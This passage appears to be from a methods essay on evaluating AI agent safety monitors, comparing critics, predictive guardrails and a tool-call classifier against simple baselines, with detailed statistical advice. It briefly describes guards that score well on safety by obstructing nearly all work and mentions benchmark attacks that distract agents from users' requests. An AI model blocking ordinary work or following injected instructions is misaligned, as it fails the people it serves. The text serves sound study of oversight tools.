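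| GLM-4.7 | 0.966 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.897 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

MiniMax lost 26 points with rollback, while GLM's average did not change. According to the paper's power calculation, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about five points, so MiniMax's loss is clear, but a small effect on GLM could have gone unnoticed. The critic was most accurate on Qwen, but Qwen still lost more than GLM.

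#### Recovery and disruption

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing tasks that the intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate d is the share of successful tasks that it turns into failures. If the agent alone fails on a share p of tasks, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d).

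In one run, Qwen alone answered 58 questions correctly and failed on 42. With the critic, it recovered 7 of the 42 failures but lost 11 of the 58 successes, so r was 16.7% and d was 19.0%. At these rates, intervention would have helped only if Qwen alone had failed on more than 53% of questions. It failed on 42%, so intervention lowered its success rate by 4 percentage points.

In every disruption the paper analyses, the agent would have answered the question within its first two steps. For example, Qwen had the correct answer immediately when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, the agent began searching, the search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of unanswered questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

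The paper concludes that the agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. This is only partly convincing, because an intervention can disrupt a task only if the agent would otherwise have succeeded, in which case the first alarm was false. In the Qwen run above, the critic intervened three or more times on 78 of the 100 questions, although Qwen would have failed only 42 on its own. The critic must therefore have interrupted Qwen repeatedly on at least 36 of the 58 questions it could answer alone. It raised these false alarms at the chosen threshold despite its high AUROC on recorded steps.

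Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect critic would achieve by intervening only on tasks that would otherwise fail. MiniMax would have gained 4.0 points instead of losing 26, GLM would have gained 4.7 points, and Qwen would have gained 7.7. Better prediction could therefore have avoided the harm, but the benefit would have been small because these agents seldom recover. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points.

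The paper's explanation of why MiniMax's performance fell most warrants some caution. The paper reports that 7.3 MiniMax tasks were disrupted for every one recovered, but its pooled counts are 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. The overall losses do not depend on those counts.

A simple rule did about as well as the trained critic here too. On Qwen, rollback with recalibrated probabilities gave a success rate of 51% at the 60% threshold and 54% at the best threshold. A rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%. All three were below Qwen's 57% success rate without intervention.

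#### The pilot test

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimating p, r and d from the paired results, and deploying the intervention only if p exceeds d / (r + d) by a safety margin.

They tried this with Qwen on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. In a pilot of 50 tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%, so the test predicted a benefit. In the full evaluation of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014).

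That result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the test was one-sided and this was the best of four settings. If the p-value is uncorrected, adjusting for the four settings gives 0.056. The paper treats the gain as directional evidence.

The pilot's estimates are also imprecise. If each of the 50 tasks ran three times, the reported rates correspond to about 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. An exact McNemar test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.23, even if repeated runs of the same task are treated as independent. The disruption rate is based on only 16 successful runs, and its Wilson interval is 33% to 77%. A pilot of this size should detect a loss like MiniMax's, but it cannot confirm a gain of two or three points.

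### Agents that change course without becoming safer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined safety violations directly. They used guards that forecast an action's consequences, as SafePred does, and compared three conditions:

- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgment.
- In the informed condition, the agent can ask for a forecast before acting and is free to ignore it.
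- In the constrained condition, the system checks each eligible action and blocks those with a risky forecast. The agent then has to propose another action, which goes through the same check.

The environment's ordinary permissions applied throughout. The next table gives scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office work. The safety score measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, resources and the flow of information.

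| Agent | Safety: none | Informed | Constrained | Completion: none | Informed | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Optional forecasts lowered the safety score for two agents and raised it for two. Some of those changes may be noise. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without predictions three times, as the baseline for three forecasting models, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. A two-point change, such as GLM's, is therefore hard to interpret. Qwen's decline is more convincing because its score fell with all three forecasters, by 3.4 to 5.9 points.

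The agents did respond to the forecasts. On HarnessAudit, they requested at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of tasks, and after receiving one they changed their next action 88% to 95% of the time. But the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became a safe one was only 0% to 20%. These percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be multiplied together. The rates of change from unsafe to safe may also come from very few cases, because the three nonzero values, 12.5%, 16.67% and 20%, are what one correction in eight, six and five cases would give.

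#### Accurate forecasts and useless ones

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether better forecasts would help, by replacing the forecasts for Qwen in the constrained condition with the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for ordinary forecasts, and completion fell from 82.4 to 78.3. Knowing the immediate result of each action did not make the agent safer over the whole task, perhaps because later steps can cause harm that no single step reveals.

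Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanation in each forecast with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5 points. They take this as a sign that the agent does not use the content of forecasts faithfully. However, the system still had the original verdict on whether each action was risky and could block the action, so the result concerns only the value of the explanation.

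Reversing the verdicts as well produced the highest safety score, 90.1, but completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule. If safety is scored without completion, a guard can therefore score well by obstructing the work, much as a classifier can reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everything.

### Where intervention helped

Blocking risky actions did raise the safety scores of all four agents on HarnessAudit, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Gemini completed no less work as a result. GLM gained the most safety but lost 8.4 points of completion, and GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.8 points of safety but lost 4.7 points of completion. Constrained agents used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as agents without predictions, so even Gemini became more expensive to run.

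On IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, while its overall success rate fell from 96.2% to 92.6%. The share completed with confirmed safety fell by 7 points for GLM and slightly for the other two agents.

SafePred's results in live use are much stronger than those from its label test. With GPT-4o as the agent, Chen and colleagues report that SafePred raised compliance with safety policies on WASP from 54.8% of tasks without a guard to 97.6%, and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard reached 92.9% compliance and 76.2% task success. Over the 84 tasks, SafePred therefore had 4 more compliant tasks and 18 more completed ones than HarmonyGuard. Only the lead in completed tasks is statistically significant, however the two guards' failures overlap.

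SafePred also gives the agent advice on what to do instead, which a label test cannot measure. The tasks probably matter too. Attacks in WASP distract the agent from the user's request, so ignoring them both keeps the agent safe and helps it finish the task. In HarnessAudit, blocking an action can stop the agent from completing the task the way it was trying to.

The evidence is weaker for delayed harms, which SafePred is mainly meant to prevent. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Chen and colleagues report that the success rate on tasks with long-term risks rose from 22.7% without a guard to 35.0% with SafePred. But no whole number of the 44 long-term tasks gives 35.0%, which is also SafePred's success rate on all 100 tasks. Subtracting the short-term successes from the total leaves 11 of 44, or 25.0%, compared with 10 without a guard. Compliance on the long-term tasks did rise, from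 41 to all 44.

Anthropic tested its tool-call classifier as part of a working system, in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers and in real sessions. The company reports that the classifier matched or beat users approving actions by hand on every measure. This comparison does not show whether a lookup table would have done as well.

Tests like these are expensive, and offline scores can reduce the number of guards that need them. A guard cannot block an unsafe call that it fails to flag, so its sensitivity limits how much harm blocking can prevent. The team can use its specificity and the expected traffic to estimate how many false alarms to plan for. Prediction also made some difference in the Qwen experiments. Intervening at random on half of the steps cut Qwen's success rate to 41.7%, well below the 54% it reached with the critic at its best threshold.

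For guards that pass such a screen, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. It adds that comparisons should allow equal numbers of attempts. An agent that retries after every alarm will sometimes succeed by luck, and it might do so just as often if the retries came at random.

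## Designing the comparison before running it

The team with the tool-call classifier is planning a new test. After 500 calls, its classifier could be anywhere from 3.9 points worse than the lookup table to 4.6 points better. The team has to decide what to claim before it labels more calls, because "better than the table" can mean several things.

| Claim | Test calls | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
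| The classifier beats the table on familiar tools | New sessions with the same tools | The per-action mean, with a tuned threshold | Paired difference in balanced accuracy |
| The classifier beats a simple rule on unseen tools | Tools that were absent from all training data | Average rates for broader categories of tool | The same difference, resampling whole tools |
| The classifier adds information to the table | New sessions with the same tools | The table alone | The classifier's coefficient in a regression, then the gain from using both |

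One of these claims can be true when another is false. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's lookup table scored higher than TS-Guard when the tools were familiar and far lower when most of them were new. A team that wants to replace its table with a classifier needs evidence that the classifier does better on familiar tools, but a team that can run both only needs evidence that the classifier adds information to the table, which is often much easier to show.

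### Testing for added information

Suppose the table gives two calls the same risk, but the classifier gives one of them a higher score. If that call is more likely to be unsafe, the classifier has information that the table lacks. A logistic regression can test for this:

log-odds of unsafe = a + b × table's log-odds + c × classifier's score

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the table's rates are correct and the classifier adds nothing, then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The team fits a, b and c on held-out calls, because the classifier may have memorised the labels of its training calls, and tests whether c differs from zero. The table's rates should be shrunk, because a raw rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds.

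The following table divides the classifier's flags in the constructed example among the six tools. It compares the number of flagged calls that were unsafe with the number expected from the tools' average rates.

| Tool | Unsafe rate | Calls the classifier flags | Unsafe calls expected among them | Unsafe calls found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete file | 66.7% | 52 | 34.7 | 37 |
| Send email | 50.0% | 32 | 16.0 | 17 |
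| Shell command | 47.4% | 32 | 15.2 | 16 |
| Write file | 9.8% | 15 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Read file | 4.4% | 6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Web search | 3.8% | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All tools | 20.0% | 140 | 67.7 | 79 |

If the classifier's flags carried no information beyond the tool's name, about 68 of the 140 flagged calls would be unsafe, but 79 are. With flagged calls scored 1 and all others 0, the regression gives c = 1.67 (standard error 0.38, p-value about 0.00001). A flagged call therefore has 5.3 times the odds of being unsafe as an unflagged call with the same table risk (95% interval 2.5 to 11).

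McNemar's test gave p-values of 1 on the same 500 calls. It compared the classifier alone with the table alone, so the unsafe file writes that only the classifier caught cancelled out the unsafe deletions that only the table caught. The regression measures what the classifier adds to the table's information. If it used full risk scores instead of verdicts, it could also account for differences between scores on the same side of the threshold.

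The result depends on the table's rates being right. If emails have become riskier since training, the classifier's score may get a positive coefficient only because it corrects the table's outdated rate for emails. The team can guard against this by giving each tool its own intercept in place of a and b, so that the coefficient reflects only differences between calls to the same tool. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a simple test of this kind, gives a p-value of about 0.000004 here. These p-values assume independent calls, so if sessions contain several calls, the team would need standard errors clustered by session.

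### A tiny p-value can go with a small gain

To use both predictors, the team could flag a call whenever the regression estimates its risk above the 20% base rate. This rule flags every deletion, email and shell command, as the table does, plus the 15 file writes that the classifier flagged. It catches 84 unsafe calls and clears 331 safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. It beats the table by 1.9 points, with a paired interval from −0.6 to +4.3, and this estimate is optimistic because the team fitted the regression on the same calls. The classifier almost certainly has information that the table lacks, but the 500 calls don't show that using it improves decisions.

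A classifier can add real information without changing any decision. Suppose it splits deletions into two halves, one with an 80% risk and the other with a 53% risk. Its coefficient would be positive, but the guard would still flag every deletion because both risks are far above the 20% threshold.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for biomarkers that doctors may add to a risk score based on facts such as age. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2013), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, prove that the AUROC of the true risks rises if the new predictor's true coefficient is nonzero and otherwise stays the same. A second significance test on the AUROC is therefore redundant. They recommend testing the coefficient once and then estimating the size of the gain. Their list of measures that must improve also includes sensitivity minus the false-positive rate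 at a threshold equal to the base rate, but the example with deletions shows that this measure can stay the same.

In the working-paper version, Pepe and colleagues apply their advice to patients with suspected narrowing of the kidney artery. They added a blood test, serum creatinine, to a score based on age, body mass index and an abnormal sound in the abdomen. Among 284 patients, creatinine's coefficient had a p-value below 0.001, and AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.82. At the base-rate threshold, their figures correspond to a rise in balanced accuracy from 71.5% to 73.0%, a gain of 1.5 points with an interval from −2.5 to +6.5.

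#### When the DeLong test is the wrong one

The DeLong test is the standard test for a difference between two AUROCs measured on the same cases. It is unreliable for nested models, such as a regression with a new predictor and the same regression without it, when an analyst compares them on the data used to fit them. In simulations by Pepe and colleagues with 100 cases and 900 controls, testing the new predictor's coefficient detected a real improvement 91% of the time, compared with 28% for the DeLong test. When there was no improvement, the DeLong test gave a false positive in 0.2% of simulations instead of the intended 5%.

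Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino explain the problem in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (2012). The test assumes that the difference in AUROC is normally distributed, which is false for nested models when the added predictor is unrelated to the outcome. They recommend testing the predictor's association with the outcome first and, if it is significant, reporting the change in AUROC with a confidence interval. In *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (2011), Vickers, Cronin and Begg add that requiring both the association and the difference in AUROC to be significant lowers the chance of detecting a real improvement.

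Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) argue in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that Vickers and colleagues blamed the AUROC for results that came from misusing the DeLong test. Whichever is to blame, the tool-call team can use the DeLong test to compare its finished classifier with its finished table on new calls, since neither is fitted to those calls. It shouldn't use the test to compare two regressions fitted on the test set, one with the classifier's score and one without.

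### Equivalence and non-inferiority

The classifier's lead in balanced accuracy was not significant, but that alone does not justify removing the classifier. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that such a result can occur either because there is no meaningful difference or because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. The study plan for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model harms it, commits the researchers beforehand not to "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

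To show equivalence, the team must first choose an equivalence margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on something practical, such as an energy budget, instead of a round number. If specificity is unchanged, a 2-point gain in balanced accuracy means catching 4 more of every 100 unsafe calls. If the team decides that a smaller gain would not justify running the classifier, its margin is 2 points.

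The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests whether the lead is above −2 points and whether it is below +2. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% on each side. Showing non-inferiority, meaning that the classifier is not worse than the table by 2 points or more, requires only the first test.

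For the 500 calls, the 90% interval is

0.375 ± 1.645 × 2.17, or −3.2 to +3.9 points

The interval includes zero, so it does not show that the classifier is better. It also extends beyond the margin on both sides, so it shows neither equivalence nor non-inferiority. The table compares this result with others the team might get.

| 90% interval for the classifier's lead | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
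|---|---|
| −3.2 to +3.9 | Inconclusive |
| −1.0 to +3.5 | Not meaningfully worse, possibly better |
| −1.1 to +1.6 | Equivalent |
| +0.2 to +0.5 | Better, but by too little to matter |
| +2.4 to +5.8 | Better by more than the margin |

The original test could not have shown equivalence within 2 points. Its 90% interval extends 3.6 points to each side, so it would have crossed that margin even if the observed lead had been zero. If the two predictors are truly equal and disagree as often as in the example, the team needs about 5,000 calls for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, or about 3,600 to show non-inferiority.

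Very large tests need a margin too. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials and warns that, with so many, an effect far too small to matter will still be statistically significant. A team with 300,000 tool calls could likewise find a statistically significant lead of 0.375 points that is too small to matter.

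#### Margins chosen after the results

Some researchers calculate the smallest margin that their data would have passed, which is 3.9 points for the 500 calls. The team can then report that the data exclude a difference of more than 3.9 points in either direction. It can't call the predictors equivalent, because it never decided that 3.9 points were negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" for this reason. One of its replications, with 33 items, had an estimate near zero but a bound of 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats it as inconclusive. Kaplan reports similar bounds next to a 5-point reference and says he had not formally fixed the reference before measuring. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest.

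An equivalence margin can also be too wide to settle a dispute. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests an explanation under which accuracy should change by at least 5 points between two conditions. The paper finds the conditions equivalent within 5 points, but notes that a difference of exactly 5 points would still be compatible with the explanation.

A classifier that catches 3 percentage points fewer of the unsafe calls but clears 3 points more of the safe ones has the same balanced accuracy as before. A team that could not accept that trade for safety reasons should set a second non-inferiority margin, on sensitivity (the share of unsafe calls caught).

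### How many calls, and which ones

To detect a true 2-point lead with 80% power, the team needs about 4,600 calls at the original mix of 20% unsafe calls. In the sample-size formula from the worked example, the unsafe term is 0.17 / 0.2 = 0.85 and the safe term is 0.0725 / 0.8 = 0.09. Unsafe calls contribute about 90% of the variance of the difference because there are fewer of them and the predictors disagree on them more often.

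Collecting a larger share of unsafe calls therefore reduces the total. With d_u and d_s again as the rates of disagreement on unsafe and safe calls, the best share is

√d_u / (√d_u + √d_s) = 0.412 / (0.412 + 0.269) = 60%

| Share unsafe | Total calls needed | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17,000 | 850 | 16,200 |
| 20% | 4,600 | 920 | 3,700 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 60% | 2,300 | 1,400 | 900 |
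| 80% | 2,800 | 2,250 | 550 |

The team doesn't need to hit 60% exactly, since a half-and-half mix takes only about 100 more calls. The 60% design uses fewer safe calls than the original mix but about 450 more unsafe ones, so it is worthwhile only if labelling is the main expense and unsafe calls aren't too hard to find.

These totals are minimums. The 17% disagreement on unsafe calls came from only 100 calls, and its interval runs from 11% to 26%. At the upper end, the 60% design would need about 3,000 calls. A design effect of 2 from related calls would double any of these totals. According to Kaplan, a test of a monitor whose misses are worse than its false alarms should aim for more than 80% power. Going from 80% to 90% takes about a third more calls.

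#### Oversampling without bias

Adding unsafe calls doesn't bias balanced accuracy, because sensitivity depends only on the unsafe calls and specificity only on the safe ones. If the table catches 78% of all unsafe calls, it will on average catch 78% of a random sample of them, whether the sample has 100 calls or 1,400. Plain accuracy and the share of alarms that are correct do change with the mix of safe and unsafe calls, so the team would have to recalculate those for real traffic. In the regression, oversampling a class shifts the intercept but doesn't change the classifier's coefficient.

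All this requires a representative sample within each class. Suppose the team doubles its unsafe calls by adding 100 unsafe deletions, because deletions are easy to find in the logs. The table flags every deletion, so its sensitivity rises from 78% to 89% and its balanced accuracy from 81.5% to 87%, although the table hasn't changed. Collecting unsafe calls from an existing guard's alarms is just as bad, because it leaves out the unsafe calls the guard missed.

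When unsafe calls are very rare, a random sample is impractical. If one call in a thousand is unsafe, the team would have to label about 1.4 million calls to find 1,400 unsafe ones. It could instead label every call that either predictor flags and a random 1 in 50 of the rest, then give each call sampled from the rest a weight of 50. The weights correct for the unequal chances of selection, but a handful of heavily weighted unsafe calls can dominate the result, so the sample sizes above no longer apply.

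Researchers sometimes deliberately produce more examples of the rare class. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) did this for a robot that predicts collisions. They collected failures from a deliberately under-trained controller, which made about 12% of their examples positive. This method supplies plenty of failures, but they may be more obvious than those of a fully trained controller. The tool-call team would have a similar problem if it wrote its unsafe calls by hand.

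### Choices to fix in advance

Before labelling the new calls, the team should write down a plan like this one.

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Primary measure | Paired difference in balanced accuracy on familiar tools |
| Margins | 2 points for balanced accuracy, 3 points for sensitivity |
| Thresholds | One for each predictor, tuned on the same validation calls |
| Training runs | Five seeds, with the average as the result |
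| Unit of resampling | The user session, or the tool for claims about unseen tools |
| Multiple testing | Holm's correction across the three claims |
| Sample size | Fixed in advance, with one analysis at the end |

The list includes the sample size because checking the results repeatedly as data comes in makes a false positive more likely. If there were no real difference, a team that tested at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stopped at the first significant result would still find one about 14% of the time.

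Zhong and colleagues show why thresholds belong in the plan. They wanted a threshold that would catch 90% of collisions. When they chose it on validation data and tested it on separate data, the system missed an average of 14% of collisions over three seeds. In a supplementary analysis of one seed, they had to choose and test the threshold on the same data, and the system missed 9.7%. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of the collisions in a dataset will miss about 10% of them by construction, so the 9.7% doesn't show how well the threshold would work on new data. Zhong and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two figures.

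They had also fixed their measures and baselines before running the experiments. In 600 simulated episodes per version, the full system's success rate was 7 points higher than that of a version with only a safety filter based on a physical model of the robot (p ≈ 0.014), and 3 points higher than that of a version with only learned ranking. They reported the 3-point gain as not significant. The p-value for the larger gain implies a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. All versions used the same random seeds, so a paired test might have been more sensitive than their unpaired one.

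#### Trying many things

With 20 independent comparisons and no true differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's correction controls this risk. It multiplies the smallest of k p-values by k, the next by k − 1 and so on, and any result lower than the one before it is raised to match. If the team's three claims have p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the corrected values are 0.012, 0.06 and 0.06, with the last raised from 0.04. The same rule is why the three gaps that missed significance in Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine language models all have a corrected p-value of 0.065.

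The correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. The team can still explore, provided it tests whatever it finds on new data. Kaplan tried seven measures of undesirable behaviour in a preliminary run and chose the two that had changed most. He then wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from the new questions. One measure fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run and by 12 with the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a measure because its first result was large. The tool-call team should expect the same for its rule of flagging a call when either predictor flags it.

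### The objection that a table only knows the benchmark

Developers of learned guards reasonably object that a table of category averages can score well without assessing whether an action is safe. A benchmark may have a few dozen tools, some of which appear only in attacks, and the table can exploit that mix but becomes useless once the tools change. Merely matching the table, they argue, is therefore weak evidence against a classifier that would keep working.

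The complaint about the table is right, but the table still belongs in the comparison because the classifier also reads the tool's name and may have learned the same mix. Without the table as a baseline, nobody can tell how much of the classifier's score comes from that mix. The team can separately test whether the classifier keeps working on new tools by holding out each tool in turn, training both predictors on the other tools, and scoring them on the one left out.

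That test needs a different baseline. A table of exact names gives every new tool the overall rate, so it flags either all the held-out calls or none and scores 50%, which almost any classifier would beat. A fairer rule uses broader categories that anyone can assign to a new tool from its documentation. In the example, deletions, emails, shell commands and file writes can change or send something, while file reads and web searches cannot. If the team holds out each tool in turn and gives it the average rate of the other tools in its group, the rule flags all the calls in the first group and none in the second. It catches 90 of the 100 unsafe calls and clears 230 of the 400 safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73.75%. A classifier that scored 65% on unseen tools would beat the table of exact names by 15 points but fall 8.75 points short of the two-category rule.

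The number of tools limits the precision of this test, because even thousands of calls to six tools are evidence about only six tools. To get an accurate confidence interval, the team would have to resample tools rather than calls. Kaplan describes a monitor for harmful fine-tuning that Nghiem and colleagues built on four kinds of training data and tested on three others, where it separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly. Testing on new categories is the right approach, but three are too few to show how often the monitor would fail on another. A team that wants to make a general claim about unseen tools should test more tools with fewer calls each.

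### What to publish

A reader can check a comparison between a classifier and a category table if the report includes the following:

- the claim, the margins and the analysis plan, with the date the team fixed them and any later changes
- how the team found and labelled the calls, with the number of safe and unsafe ones for each tool in the training and test sets
- the difference in balanced accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, each with a paired interval, and the number of discordant calls in each class
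- the classifier's coefficient next to the table's log-odds, and the gain from using both on new calls
- the results on held-out tools, with the broader categories used as the baseline
- every model, threshold and measure that the team tried
- one row for each test call, with an identifier, the session, the tool, the label, and both predictors' scores and verdicts for each seed

The last item lets other people recalculate most of the rest, and it can leave out the text of the calls if that is private. The identifiers matter as much as the scores. *The Deterministic Horizon* had results for 5,000 test cases in each condition but no record of which results belonged to the same case. It therefore could not use McNemar's test, which would have required no further model runs, and based its equivalence test on the averages of three runs.
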